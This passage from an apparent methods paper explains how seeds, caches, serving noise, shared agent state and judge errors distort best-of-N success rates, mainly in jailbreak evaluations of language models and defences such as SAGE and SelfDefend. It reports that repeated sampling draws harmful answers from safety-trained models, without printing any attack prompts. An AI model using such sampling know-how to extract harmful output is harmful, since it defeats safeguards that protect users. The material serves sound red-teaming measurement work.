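The case against counting these draws as separate attempts is that the amount of noise depends on things that have nothing to do with the model. *CoRun* warns that this noise makes comparisons between models sensitive to incidental serving conditions, and Zhang and colleagues treated their hundred draws as one attempt repeated. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same version and settings through Amazon and through Anthropic's service, but a hundred draws through Amazon would have been close to exact copies, while a hundred through Anthropic would have varied more. How the tester sends requests also matters, because sending a hundred at once creates a different load from sending them one at a time.

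Serving noise also doesn't vary independently from draw to draw. Draws processed in the same batch share a batch size, and *CoRun* notes that most fast operations give a token the same result at any position in a batch of a given shape. Identical prompts in the same batch will therefore probably get identical rounding. A tester can't assume that ten such draws are as good as ten taken at different times of day, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N doesn't apply to them.

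Even when the noise does vary, it produces much less variety than sampling does. In the example "So long and thanks for", the probabilities of 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the" correspond to a gap of about 0.29 between the raw scores. Du and colleagues found that switching number formats typically moved a score by about 0.026. An error of that size would almost never make "the" overtake "all", whereas sampling at temperature 1 would pick "the" a third of the time. Serving noise can change which token is picked only when the top tokens are almost tied, so a response that begins with a less likely token may never appear, no matter how many draws the tester takes.

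The draws count as attempts when the claim is about one service and the draws are made under the same conditions its users face. Suppose a company sells a tool that sends each customer's question to a hosted model at temperature zero, and customers can resend a question but can't change the settings. A tester who resends questions through the tool, at times when customers would use it, measures what those customers would get. The result applies to that tool during that period, and it could change if the provider moved the same model to other hardware.

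When a claim is about the model itself, the critics are right, and a hundred greedy draws from a fixed prompt are one attempt with some noise added. Such claims include comparisons between models or between ways of preparing prompts, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and any result that other testers should be able to reproduce. They also include most safety claims about open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them on other hardware and raise the temperature.

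A success that appears only because of serving noise is still a real response from the model. A safety tester who finds one harmful answer among a hundred nearly identical responses has therefore shown that the model can produce it. If all hundred attempts fail, the tester has learned little more than that the greedy response fails.

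## Seeds, caches and shared state that link draws at any temperature

Raising the temperature above zero lets a fixed prompt produce different responses, but it doesn't guarantee independent attempts. Draws still repeat each other if they use the same random numbers, or if a cache returns a stored response instead of calling the model. In tests of agents, which take many steps and use tools such as a command line, one run can also change the conditions for the next.

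Setting the number of repeats doesn't guarantee that the draws are independent. *Accuracy Evaluation Scenarios*, from the documentation for the benchmark tool AISBench, defines one such setting as the number of "independent" repeated inferences per request. But the user enters only a number, and the documentation describes no check of the seed, temperature or cache.

### The same seed on every call

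If a tester sends the same seed with all hundred calls on an item, every call uses the same random numbers and therefore, apart from serving noise, returns the same response. In an example from Cohere's *Predictable Outputs*, two calls with seed 45 and a request to "say a random word" both return "onomatopoeia". The example sets no temperature, so it runs at Cohere's default of 0.3.

Using the same seed for every request is good for debugging, but in a best-of-N evaluation it turns the draws into copies. People usually set a seed to make results reproducible, and OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* advises developers who want "mostly deterministic" outputs to pick any integer and reuse it across requests.

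A fixed seed, like greedy decoding, gives each prompt only one response, so only a change of prompt can produce a new attempt. Zhang and colleagues found their copies in runs that combined temperature zero with a fixed seed. A tester fixing such a run should change the seed handling as well as the temperature, because raising the temperature alone may only produce a hundred copies of a different response.

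Serving noise can disguise these copies. In the example "So long and thanks for", a random number of 0.439 picks "all" when that word has a probability of 0.44. If rounding lowers the probability to 0.438, the same number picks "the". The two responses differ from that word on, even though both calls used the same random numbers.

Testers can fix this by sending a different seed with each draw and storing it with the response. Another tester can then reproduce the whole set, and no two draws share their random numbers. LMSYS added a per-request seed to SGLang along with its deterministic mode, so testers can have both reproducible serving and separate attempts.

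The seeds must also differ between machines. Suppose four workers make 25 draws each, and each worker starts from its own number (0, 1, 2 or 3) and adds one for every draw. The first worker uses seeds 0 to 24, the second 1 to 25, the third 2 to 26 and the fourth 3 to 27, so the hundred draws use only 28 different seeds. Starting each worker at 25 times its number instead gives seeds 0 to 99 with no overlap.

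### Workers and restarts that begin alike

Draws can share random numbers even if no request carries a seed, because vLLM also has a seed for the whole program that sets the state of its random generators at startup. According to the documentation that covered both of its engines, the older engine, V0, set no seed by default, so each run gave different results above temperature zero. In V1 the seed defaults to 0, and results are consistent between runs even above temperature zero, according to vLLM's current documentation. A script that produced new draws each time it started under V0 may therefore repeat the old ones under V1.

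Within a single run, the random number generator advances after each draw, so the responses differ. Duplicates appear when a tester combines runs that started from the same seed. Suppose four workers each start their own copy of vLLM with the default seed and make 25 draws on the same item. Each worker uses the same random numbers for its first draw, its second, and so on, so the tester has 25 attempts, each stored four times, instead of 100. Reading one worker's output won't reveal the problem, because its 25 responses all differ.

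Restarting a run can also repeat draws. If a run crashes after 60 draws and the tester restarts it for the remaining 40, the new process starts again from seed 0. Draws 61 to 100 then repeat draws 1 to 40, so the tester has only 60 independent attempts.

When workers share a seed, serving noise can keep their draws from being exact copies, unless the tester makes the scheduling deterministic or turns on batch invariance. vLLM's example of reproducible output fixes the scheduling and samples at temperature 0.8 with seed 42. If a tester turns on deterministic serving but leaves every worker on the same seed, the draws will be closer to exact copies.

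vLLM V1 doesn't let users turn off the program's seed. According to vLLM, this is because its worker processes sometimes have to sample the same output, for instance in speculative decoding, a method of speeding up generation. The tester therefore has to give each copy of the program its own seed and use a new one after every restart.

### When a report lists "seed 0"

A seed in a published list of settings can be hard to interpret. In *Ollama*, a short developer's note, Leimstädtner reports that Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, by default gives slightly different results each time for the same prompt. But Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* lists a default temperature of 0.8 and a default seed of 0, and says that setting the seed to a specific number makes the model generate the same text for the same prompt. These entries suggest that Ollama repeats itself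 by default.

Ollama's code explains the discrepancy. The sampler runs without a fixed seed only if the seed is −1. Any other value, including 0, seeds a new generator with that number. The default in the code is −1, not the 0 given in the reference. ollama-d's *OllamaOptions.seed* (2026), from a third-party package for calling Ollama, describes 0 as a random seed, which conflicts with the code.

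If a report lists seed 0, the tester may have sent 0 with every call, which would produce identical draws. The tester may also have copied the default from the documentation while the program sampled without a fixed seed.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, list seed 0 and temperature 0.8 for two models that they ran through Ollama. They then sent 50 harmful requests to one of these models, Llama 2, 100 times each in their original wording, and they describe the decoding settings as unchanged. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases passed none of the requests on the single response from the main test, but it passed at least one of the hundred responses to every request. That judge always gives the same text the same label, so at least one response to every request must have differed from the one in the main test. If Ollama had applied seed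 0 to each call, all hundred should have been copies of that response.

The paper doesn't establish what made the responses vary or how many different ones each hundred contained. An auditor would have expected copies from the settings alone, and the results can't show that there were a hundred separate attempts. A record of the seed actually sent with each call would have shown what made the responses vary, and the stored responses would show how many were different.

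### Stored responses

Many evaluation tools can cache model responses, so that a tester can change the scoring program and rerun it without paying for the same calls again. Before each call, the tool builds a key from parts of the request, such as the model's name, the prompt and the temperature. If the cache holds a response with the same key, the tool returns it instead of calling the model. A high temperature makes no difference, because no sampling takes place. Two draws on an item stay separate only if the key includes something that differs between them.

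Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the repeat number in its cache key. UK AISI's *Caching* says this is done to ensure distinct generations for each "epoch", Inspect's term for a repeat. But users can turn this off by setting `per_epoch=False`, and a hundred repeats of a fixed prompt can then all receive the first stored response.

The testing tool promptfoo also keeps repeats apart. According to promptfoo's *Caching*, each repeat has its own section of the cache, so a run with 100 repeats can store 100 different responses. But if a tester runs the evaluation again within 14 days to add another 100 draws, promptfoo can return the first 100 responses again, leaving the tester with 200 stored draws from only 100 attempts. To get new responses, the tester has to switch the cache off.

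DSPy, a library for writing programs that call language models, caches by default, so repeating a call gives the same outputs, according to its *Language Models*. A loop that makes the same call 100 times at temperature 1 therefore yields only one attempt. To get a fresh response, users need to give each call a unique "rollout_id" and set a temperature above zero. To prevent greedy copies, DSPy also raises the temperature when a program asks for several rollouts, and otherwise gives a warning, according to its release notes.

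A fourth approach is to cache only responses that shouldn't vary. lmms-eval's *Response Cache* describes this for a tool that tests models on images as well as text. The tool sends every request with a temperature above zero to the model and never stores the response for reuse.

| Tool | Caching on by default? | Identical calls above temperature zero | How to get new draws on a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
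| Inspect | No | Separate for each repeat, unless the user changes the option | Leave the cache off or clear it |
| promptfoo | Yes | Separate for each repeat | Switch the cache off or clear it |
| DSPy | Yes | Same stored response, unless each call has its own ID | Use new IDs or switch the cache off |
| lmms-eval, main cache | No | Always go to the model | Nothing needed |

An older cache in lmms-eval can return old responses after the temperature has changed, because it stores one response per item under a key that contains only the task's name and the item's ID. If a tester finds identical responses in a run at temperature 0, raises the temperature to 1 and runs the test again with this cache on, the tool returns the old greedy responses. The tester could easily conclude that sampling makes no difference to the model.

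Caches can also mix model versions. Some model names are aliases that a provider occasionally points at a new version. UK AISI recommends using the full version name, because a cache that identifies the model only by its alias will keep returning responses from the old version. A tester who uses the alias and adds draws a few days later may combine responses from two versions under one name.

Switching off the cache in the testing tool may not be enough, because a service between the tool and the model can have its own. CoreWeave, a cloud company, offers a response cache that replays a stored answer byte for byte, even at a nonzero temperature. It is off unless a request enables it. Most large providers also offer *prompt caching*, which stores the model's work on the input text rather than the response. The model still samples a new answer, so the tester can leave prompt caching on.

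Counting calls is a quick way to check for a response cache. A test with 100 items and 100 draws per item should appear in the provider's usage records as 10,000 calls. If the records show only 100, the tool copied the rest. Reusing stored responses is fine when the tester has changed only the judge, since the attempts should then stay the same.

### Shared state between agent runs

When the tested system is an agent, one draw is a whole run, from reading the task through running commands and editing files until the model stops. Fresh seeds and an empty cache don't make these runs independent if they share a machine. An earlier run may leave files, logs or a record of its changes where a later run can find them. It may also use up a resource the later run needs.

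A solution left behind by a successful run inflates the success count if later runs submit it. Suppose a tester makes ten runs on a programming task. The first four fail, the fifth succeeds and leaves its solution in a shared folder, and the last five find it and submit it. The tester records six successes, and the subset formula gives coverage at 2 as 1 − C(4, 2)/C(10, 2), or 0.87. If the last five runs had started clean and failed, the formula would have given 0.20. Coverage at 10 is 1 in both cases, so a tester who reports only that figure won't notice the problem.

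Partial work can raise coverage at 10 as well. If the third run solves half the task and leaves notes, the fourth may finish it, although neither could have done the whole task alone. The result then measures what the runs can do by building on each other's work.

Shared resources usually lower the success rate instead. One run may fill the disk or lock a test account, and every later run then fails for a reason unrelated to the model. Simultaneous runs may compete for memory or exceed a provider's request limit. In a safety test, this could make an agent look safer than it is, because harmful attempts failed for technical reasons.

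Both problems leave traces in the order of the runs. Independent runs should succeed about equally often whether they come first or last, so a tester can compare the success rate of the first runs across the whole test set with that of the last runs. Failures on unrelated items that occur at the same time with the same error message suggest a shared resource. The comparison can miss runs that affect each other without any pattern by position, for example when they all start together.

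The remedy is to start every run from a fresh copy of the same environment, with its own files and accounts and a fixed share of memory and processing time. The tester also has to reset anything outside that copy, such as a shared database. If a run fails because of the infrastructure, the tester can discard and repeat it, but should decide beforehand which error messages qualify. Deciding afterwards makes it tempting to repeat only the unsuccessful runs.

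A response cache can make one agent run copy the start of another. Inspect's cache key includes the message history, which contains the results of the agent's earlier commands. If the user has turned off separate caching for repeats, the second run receives the same first action as the first run. If that action gives the same result, the histories still match and the next action comes from the cache too. This can continue until a command returns something different, such as the current time. The final records may then differ even though the model made many of the decisions only once.

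Some products deliberately keep an agent's notes from one task to the next. A tester who wants to know how such a product improves with use should leave the notes in place. But the runs then form one sequence, and to get a second independent attempt the tester has to clear the notes and restart the sequence.

### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

In other tests, each attempt uses the results of the last by design. In a capability test, a program may send the error messages from a failed solution back to the model and ask for a correction. In a safety test, a second model may revise the request after each refusal. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, need not describe such tests, because it gives every attempt the same chance of success.

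The subset formula also fails, because it assumes that the order of the attempts doesn't matter. Suppose a search always needs feedback from four failed attempts on an item before it succeeds on the fifth. For N = 4, the formula gives 1 − C(4, 4)/C(5, 4), or 0.80, but a search that stopped after four attempts would never succeed.

Early stopping distorts the results even without feedback. If a tester makes independent attempts on an item until one succeeds, the record always contains exactly one success, at the end. For an item with a true success rate of 0.1, the share of successes in such a record averages about 0.26, because an early success produces a short record with a large share of successes.

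The tester can still use the position of the first success to measure coverage at any N up to the attempt limit, by counting the items solved within the first N attempts. This doesn't require the subset formula, and it also works for a search with feedback, as long as the search doesn't plan its early steps around the total number of attempts allowed.

The result also depends on which judge stops the search. If the search's judge wrongly passes a response, the search ends, and a stricter judge may later reject that response. The item then counts as a failure, although the next attempt might have succeeded. If the same model both stops the search and judges the final response, one mistake can end the search and count as a success. Nguyen and colleagues disclose this overlap in their study, where one model guided some of the searches and was also one of the final judges.

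The number of responses in such a test doesn't reliably indicate the number of attempts. One method in the same study ran five searches per request, each with up to five rounds of rewording. It could produce 25 responses, but the final evaluation chose among only the five last revisions. A report could list this as N = 25 or N = 5. If the searches start separately and don't share information, there are five independent attempts, each a search of up to five rounds.

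Nguyen and colleagues also ran this method with a single search. On one model, it succeeded on 16% of requests, down from 64% with five searches. If every search had an independent 16% chance on every request, five searches would succeed on 58% of requests, close to the measured 64%. The comparison is rough because it ignores differences between requests and each figure comes from a single run on 50 requests. Giving a second method five responses instead of one raised its success rate from 32% to 66%, moving it from behind the first method's five-search result to ahead of it.

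To measure how reliably a search works, a tester has to repeat the whole search. Each repetition starts from the original item with new seeds, an empty history and a clean environment, and counts as a success only if it finds an answer within its limit. The subset formula applies to these success and failure labels. With 20 searches on an item, of which 3 succeeded, coverage at 5 searches is 1 − C(17, 5)/C(20, 5), or 0.60. If each search may use up to 25 responses, 5 searches can take as many as 125, so this figure shouldn't be compared directly with coverage at 5 from single draws.

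## How copied draws distort the result

The subset formula still works on exact copies, but it gives the same result at every N. Suppose a greedy run succeeds on 30 of 100 items. Its coverage is then 30% at N = 1, 10 and 100. That is the correct success rate for one greedy attempt, but the label "N = 100" is wrong because readers will think the model had 100 tries at each item.

### Successes that copies hide

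If a model solves an item on 2% of sampled draws, it has about a 0.87 chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.98^100). With greedy decoding, all 100 draws are copies of one response, which is probably a failure, so the item would probably show no successes. When the copies come from a repeated seed or a cache, they all repeat one sampled response, which has a 2% chance of being a success, so coverage at 100 would average 0.02 over many runs.

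Often only some of the draws are copies. If an item's stored draws contain d separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^d, however many copies there are. In the earlier examples, four workers with the same seed produced 25 separate attempts in 100 draws, and a restarted run produced 60.

| Separate attempts among 100 draws | p = 0.001 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
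| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.996 |
| 60 | 0.06 | 0.70 | over 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.87 | over 0.999 |

Copying also lowers coverage at smaller values of N. Suppose the 100 draws are five attempts stored 20 times each. A random subset of five draws contains only 3.4 different attempts on average. For the item with p = 0.02, coverage at 5 is about 0.07 instead of 0.10.

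Copying lowers coverage most for items with a low but not tiny success rate. For N = 100, the loss peaks at a success rate of about 0.045, where 100 independent attempts should give a coverage of 0.99 and 100 copies of one sampled response give 0.045 on average. The loss is small for an item with a rate of 0.9, because one attempt usually succeeds, and for an item with a rate of 0.00001, because even 100 independent attempts would almost certainly fail.

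In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured coverage at both temperatures by sending a fixed prompt for each request 100 times. They compared an undefended model with two of the defences described earlier. SAGE has the tested model assess the request as it answers, while SelfDefend uses a separate model at temperature zero. The table shows how many of the 100 requests had at least one success at temperature 1, followed by the number at temperature zero.

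| Tested model | No defence | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

A tester who tested Gemma only at temperature zero would have reported that SAGE stopped every attack. On Qwen, the two defences performed about equally at temperature 1, but SAGE seemed far better at temperature zero. Copying can therefore change the ranking of two defences even when it affects both.

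Copying doesn't account for all of the fall, because temperature also changes which responses the model tends to give. Still, the pattern fits the arithmetic of copied draws. In an earlier round at temperature 1, SAGE let through 4.69% of single draws on Llama-3.1-8B, but 67% of requests had at least one success in 100 draws. Without a defence, about half of single draws succeeded and coverage was 95%, so copying could reduce coverage by less.

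The comparison is even less fair if only one side contains copies. In the original defective run, one way of preparing prompts had 100 attempts per item and the other had one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that repeated sampling changes the quantity a success rate estimates. It likens one study's comparison of the best of 392 responses from one method with a single response from another to comparing two-year survival in a treated group with three-year survival in a control group. When only one side contains copies, both columns may be labelled "N = 100", so readers can't see the mismatch.

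### Successes that serving noise adds

Serving noise can raise coverage above the greedy success rate. Suppose a tester makes 100 greedy draws from a fixed prompt on each of 100 items. Ten items always succeed and 70 always fail. On the other 20, two tokens are nearly tied at some point in the response, and rounding changes the outcome on 3% of draws. Ten of these normally succeed and ten normally fail.

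A single pass over the test set has an expected 10 + 10 × 0.97 + 10 × 0.03 = 20 successes. Changes in the two directions cancel, so the single-draw success rate is 20%.

Over 100 draws, the changes no longer cancel. An item that normally succeeds still counts if three of its draws fail, while an item that normally fails needs only one success to count. If the changes are independent, each of those ten items has a 0.95 chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97^100), which adds 9.5 items on average. The tester reports coverage of about 29.5%, although only the rounding varied between draws.

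The size of the increase depends on the server. If it processes the draws in ten batches and every draw in a batch gets the same rounding, there are only ten chances for a change. Each of the ten items then has a 0.26 chance of success, and expected coverage is 22.6%.

Suppose greedy decoding solves 20% of the items and sampling would have solved 60% in 100 tries. A reported score of 29.5% then overstates the greedy success rate by 9.5 points and understates the 100-attempt result by 30.5 points. The tester can't correct either error from the score alone.

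This makes the temperature-zero results of Zhang and colleagues harder to interpret. On undefended Qwen, 86 requests had at least one success at temperature zero, but the usual greedy response may have succeeded on fewer. Some requests may have counted only because of a rare change in the text or a single judge error. The difference can be large, as in GPT-4o's 19-point gain over ten runs on college mathematics.

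### Labels that add no information

With 100 items and 100 draws each, a tester has 10,000 labels. If each item's draws are copies of one another, those labels contain only 100 separate results. Treating repeated measurements of the same thing as independent cases, which statisticians call *pseudoreplication*, makes error bars too narrow.

The *design effect* measures the problem. Suppose each label has variance v, and any two labels on the same item have correlation r. The variance of the sum of m labels is mv + m(m − 1)rv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

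(v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the labels were independent, the variance of their mean would be v/m, so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r. The effective number of observations is the total number of labels divided by the design effect. The last column below shows the 95% margin of error for an average success rate of 20%.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective observations from 10,000 labels | Margin of error |
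|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | ±0.8 points |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 917 | ±2.6 points |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 198 | ±5.6 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | ±7.8 points |

A high r does not prove copying, because labels on the same item are also correlated when items differ in difficulty. For genuine attempts, r equals the variance of the items' success rates divided by μ(1 − μ), where μ is their average. For the simulated items described earlier, with an average rate of about 0.09, r is about 0.19, so a test with 10,000 genuine attempts has only about 517 effective observations. If each item's draws were five attempts stored 20 times each, r would rise to about 0.34 and the effective observations would fall to 287.

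This correction is right for the average per-draw success rate if the tester wants to generalise from these items to others like them. If the claim covers only these 100 items, differences in difficulty no longer add uncertainty, and r should measure only copying within an item. It is then the chance that two of an item's stored draws, picked at random, are copies of the same attempt. With five attempts stored 20 times each, that chance is 19/99. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 19/99 = 20, which leaves 100/20 = 5 effective draws per item, the same as the number of separate attempts.

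When some attempts have more copies than others, the effective number of draws is different for the average success rate and for coverage. Suppose one response appears 96 times and four others appear once each. The average depends almost entirely on the response with 96 copies, so the item has only about 1.1 effective draws for that measure. But coverage at 100 needs only one success, so all five attempts count equally towards it. For an item with p = 0.02, the chance of at least one success among the five is 0.10.

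The design effect is therefore the wrong correction for coverage at N. Coverage gives each item one value, and its standard error depends on how those values vary between items. In the run that succeeded on 30 of 100 items, the 95% margin is about ±9 points. That margin is fair for the success rate of one greedy attempt, but widening it wouldn't make the result an estimate of how many items would succeed in 100 real tries.

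Resampling the stored data doesn't solve this either. Zhang and colleagues computed their intervals by repeatedly resampling both the items and the draws. If all the draws on an item have the same label, every resample of them will too, so the interval can't show what fresh attempts would have produced.

Coverage from independent attempts can also vary between runs when successes are rare. On Gemma with SAGE, where 0.22% of single draws succeeded, coverage at 100 draws was 15% in one run and 8% in another. A difference of that size doesn't show that one of the runs contained copies.

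### Judge errors over many draws

If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of passing at least one of 100 failures, as shown earlier. Nguyen and colleagues put the risk at 39.5% for 50 responses. To keep the risk below 5% at N = 100, the judge could wrongly pass only about one failure in 2,000.

Copying changes how many chances the judge has to make a mistake. The table shows how often an item would count as a success when none of its draws succeeded, for a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failures.

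| | Judge always labels the same text the same way | Judge's errors vary at random between readings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of one failure | 1% | 63% |
| 100 different failures | Up to 63% | 63% |

With 100 different failures, a deterministic judge's risk reaches 63% only if its errors on them are unrelated. The risk is lower if the judge tends to make the same mistake about all the responses to an item.

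Replacing copies with real attempts can raise coverage both because more items are solved and because the judge has more chances to pass a wrong answer. Suppose one attempt per item succeeds on 10% of items, 100 attempts succeed on 40%, and the judge wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts. With copies and a deterministic judge, the tester reports about 10.9%. With 100 separate attempts and independent judge errors, the judge wrongly passes at least one attempt on about 63% of the unsolved items, so the tester reports 40% plus 63% of the other 60%, or about 78%. Only 30 points of that 67-point increase come from solving more items.

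Missed successes have the opposite pattern. If a judge misses 20% of successes and its errors are unrelated, it has about a one-in-ten-million chance of missing all of ten different successful draws. If the ten draws are copies, a deterministic judge that misses one misses them all, so the item still has a 20% chance of being marked as a failure.

Zhang and colleagues compared two judges on the same 310,000 stored responses. The judges' labels matched on 87.6% of the responses, but coverage differed by 58 percentage points for one combination of model, defence and prompting method. One judge was a classifier that often labelled a response harmful because it repeated the request, even if the response gave no help. This classifier gave the higher figure in 16 of the 17 combinations where coverage differed by at least five points.

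Coverage is less sensitive to the judge when real successes are common. On undefended Qwen, switching to a stronger judge lowered the single-draw success rate from 67.3% to 51.8%, but coverage at 100 stayed at 98%. Because about half of the draws still succeeded, almost every item had at least one success left after the new judge rejected others.

A lenient definition of success also affects the result more when there are many draws. With SAGE in place, Zhang and colleagues found at least one success on 67 requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 22 for Qwen and 15 for Gemma. When they counted only responses with specific, usable details, the numbers fell to 24, 8 and 1.

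### One hundred answers to the same request

The results of the repeated-request experiment by Nguyen and colleagues reflect both real variation between responses and uncertainty about the judge. For the 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 described earlier, the table compares the share that succeeded in the single response from the main test with the share that succeeded at least once in the 100 responses.

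| Judge | One response | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Check for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language model with written criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Informal reading by an author | Not reported | About 42% |

A separate scoring model first chose one of the 100 responses for the classifier. The refusal-phrase check passes any text that contains none of the phrases on its list. Some responses were incoherent text that used words from the request. Such a check can pass these responses even though nobody would find them useful.

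In principle, all the successes behind the model judge's 50% could be false positives. If the judge passed 0.7% of failures at random, it would pass at least one of 100 responses on about 50% of requests (1 − 0.993^100), even if every response had failed. This is unlikely, because in the informal reading the author found real successes on about 42% of requests and largely agreed with the model judge on the ones it had passed. But the author's criteria were subjective, and the study didn't separately validate the model judge.

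Nguyen and colleagues think repeated sampling reveals that safety training makes some harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out. They call this a hypothesis because extra samples may also produce more incoherent text that gets past a judge. One author's reading supports it but can't give a precise rate.

If the hundred responses had all been copies of the one in the main test, the refusal-phrase check would have reported 0% instead of 100%. The other two judges would also have reported 0% unless their verdicts changed between readings. A reader who saw "0% in 100 tries" would have concluded that Llama 2 refused these requests very reliably.

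### When every verdict must agree

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) used the opposite rule from coverage. They asked a judge for up to ten verdicts and counted a success only if every verdict was "harmful". The success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of prompting method, tested model and judge as they raised the required number of verdicts from one to ten.

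With the judge at temperature zero, the success rate was the same for one verdict as for ten. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the success rate by 15 to 54 points. The largest fall was from 86% to 32%, for a method that spreads a request over several turns, with ten verdicts required. (The paper's introduction describes the 54 points as inflation, but the detailed results show a fall.)

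When a judge reads the same response several times, randomness in its verdicts lowers the result if every reading must pass and raises it if one pass is enough. A borderline response that passes half the time has a 0.1% chance of passing all ten readings and a 99.9% chance of passing at least one. If the judge always gives the same text the same label, both rules give the same result.

The exact sizes of these falls are uncertain, though their direction is what probability theory would predict. Monteuuis and colleagues mention an evaluation set of ten prompts but give 1,000 when they describe the confidence intervals. With ten prompts, one changed verdict in a run moves the result by ten points.

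Copies of the model's responses also have opposite effects under the two rules. A tester who stores copies can understate what the model achieves in many tries and overstate how consistently it achieves it. If the model succeeds on an item half the time, for example, ten independent attempts have about a 0.1% chance of all succeeding, while ten copies of one attempt have a 50% chance.

### Predictions beyond the stored draws

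Errors from copying can grow when a tester uses the draws to predict coverage at a larger N. SABER, a method from Feng and colleagues, starts by counting the successes in a small number of draws on each item, such as 100.

It then uses a Beta distribution to estimate how success rates vary between items. This is a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. The method chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. It allows for chance in each count, so an item with no successes in 100 draws can still have a small positive success rate.

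Averaging the failure probability (1 − p)^N over the Beta distribution gives the share of items still unsolved after N attempts. For large N, it is approximately

(Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)) × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The version of the method that performed best in most tests starts from the coverage measured at n draws:

coverage at N ≈ 1 − (1 − coverage at n) × (n/N)^α

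Suppose coverage at 100 is 60% and α is 0.4. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unsolved share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40. The unsolved share falls from 40% to 16%, so predicted coverage is 84%. A smaller α means more items with success rates close to zero, and therefore slower growth. (One passage in the paper says the reverse, which contradicts its own formula.)

Feng and colleagues used 100 draws to predict the result of 1,000 attempts for each of twelve combinations. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut described earlier. SABER's worst prediction was 82.54%, against a measured 88.59%.

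SABER assumes that attempts on the same item are independent, which copied draws are not. If all 100 draws are exact copies, every item has either 0 or 100 successes. The best-fitting Beta distribution then puts almost all items at a success rate of 0 or 1, and α shrinks towards zero. With α at zero, (n/N)^α is 1, so predicted coverage at 1,000 attempts equals measured coverage at 100 draws. The calculation therefore predicts that further attempts will never help, although the data contain only one attempt per item. The prediction also appears better supported than it is, because the calculation counts 100 copies of a failure as 100 separate failures.

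Feng and colleagues describe an extension for items that can never succeed. If a share π of the items has a success rate of exactly zero, coverage levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%. Verine and colleagues use a similar adjustment in capability testing and find it especially informative when many success rates are close to zero. But a solvable item whose 100 draws are copies of one failure looks the same as an item that can't be solved, so a tester could conclude from a greedy run with 30% coverage that 70% of the items are impossible.

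Partial copying also leads to predictions that are much too low. For example, if items' true success rates follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, true coverage is 0.74 at 100 attempts and 0.89 at 1,000. If the 100 stored draws are really five attempts, each stored 20 times, measured coverage at 100 is only 0.29. Fitting the model to a very large test set with this copying gives an α of about 0.07 and a predicted coverage at 1,000 of about 0.39. The error comes from both the low measured coverage at 100 and the low α.

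Serving noise can instead make the fit predict further growth with N, because a few changed outcomes among 100 greedy draws look like rare successes in a real search. That growth would depend on the server continuing to produce new rounding differences.

If a judge's verdicts vary randomly, the forecast success rate can rise with more attempts even when every draw is an exact copy. Feng and colleagues assume that each attempt includes a fresh response and a fresh verdict. If a judge with a random 1% false-positive rate labels copies of one failure, the labels are independent and each has the same chance of being a success, so they satisfy the statistical model's assumption. Over 1,000 readings, the judge would almost certainly pass at least one copy. A correct forecast for these labels would therefore be close to 100%, even though the tested model failed its only attempt.

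## Detecting copies by counting distinct prompts and responses

A tester who has stored every prompt and response can look for copies without rerunning the model, by counting the distinct prompts sent and the distinct responses received for each item. The tester also needs the sampling settings to interpret these counts, because independent attempts sometimes match and copies sometimes differ.

### The procedure

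The check runs separately on each cell of an evaluation.

```
for each cell:
    for each item:
        P = number of different prompts among the N draws
        R = number of different responses among the N draws
    report median, 10th percentile and minimum of P
    report median, 10th percentile and minimum of R / N
    warn if R / N is far below 1
    warn if P = 1 and the draws used greedy decoding or one shared seed
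```

R/N is the *distinct-response ratio*, and Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing its median over items with every best-of-N result.

P should count distinct prompts as the tested model received them, because a defence that paraphrases requests can turn one prompt into a hundred. If P is 1, any independence between draws has to come from sampling. If P is 100, each of the 100 draws used a different prompt, but those prompts may still test a filter in the same way if the filter ignores the feature that varies.

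R should count whole responses, before any software extracts the final answer. Two responses match only if every character matches. The tester should first remove any timestamps or request numbers that the software added to the stored text, or every copy will count as a distinct response.

When copies are exact, the ratio is also roughly the fraction of draws that are separate attempts. In the earlier examples, it would be 0.25 for the four workers that shared a seed and 0.60 for the run that restarted after 60 draws.

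### Why the median isn't enough

The median ratio of distinct responses to draws can be 1.00 even when almost half the items return copies. Suppose 100 items are drawn 100 times each, and an old cache returns the same stored response on every draw for 40 of them. If the other 60 items get 100 different responses each, the median is still 1.00. But if every item has a true success rate of 0.02, coverage at 100 draws averages about 0.53 instead of 0.87.

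The minimum in this example is 0.01, which suggests a problem with at least one item, but a single item with a one-word answer would produce the same minimum in a run without a fault. The 10th percentile, the value that a tenth of the items fall at or below, distinguishes the two cases. It is 0.01 with the faulty cache and close to 1 with a single one-word item.

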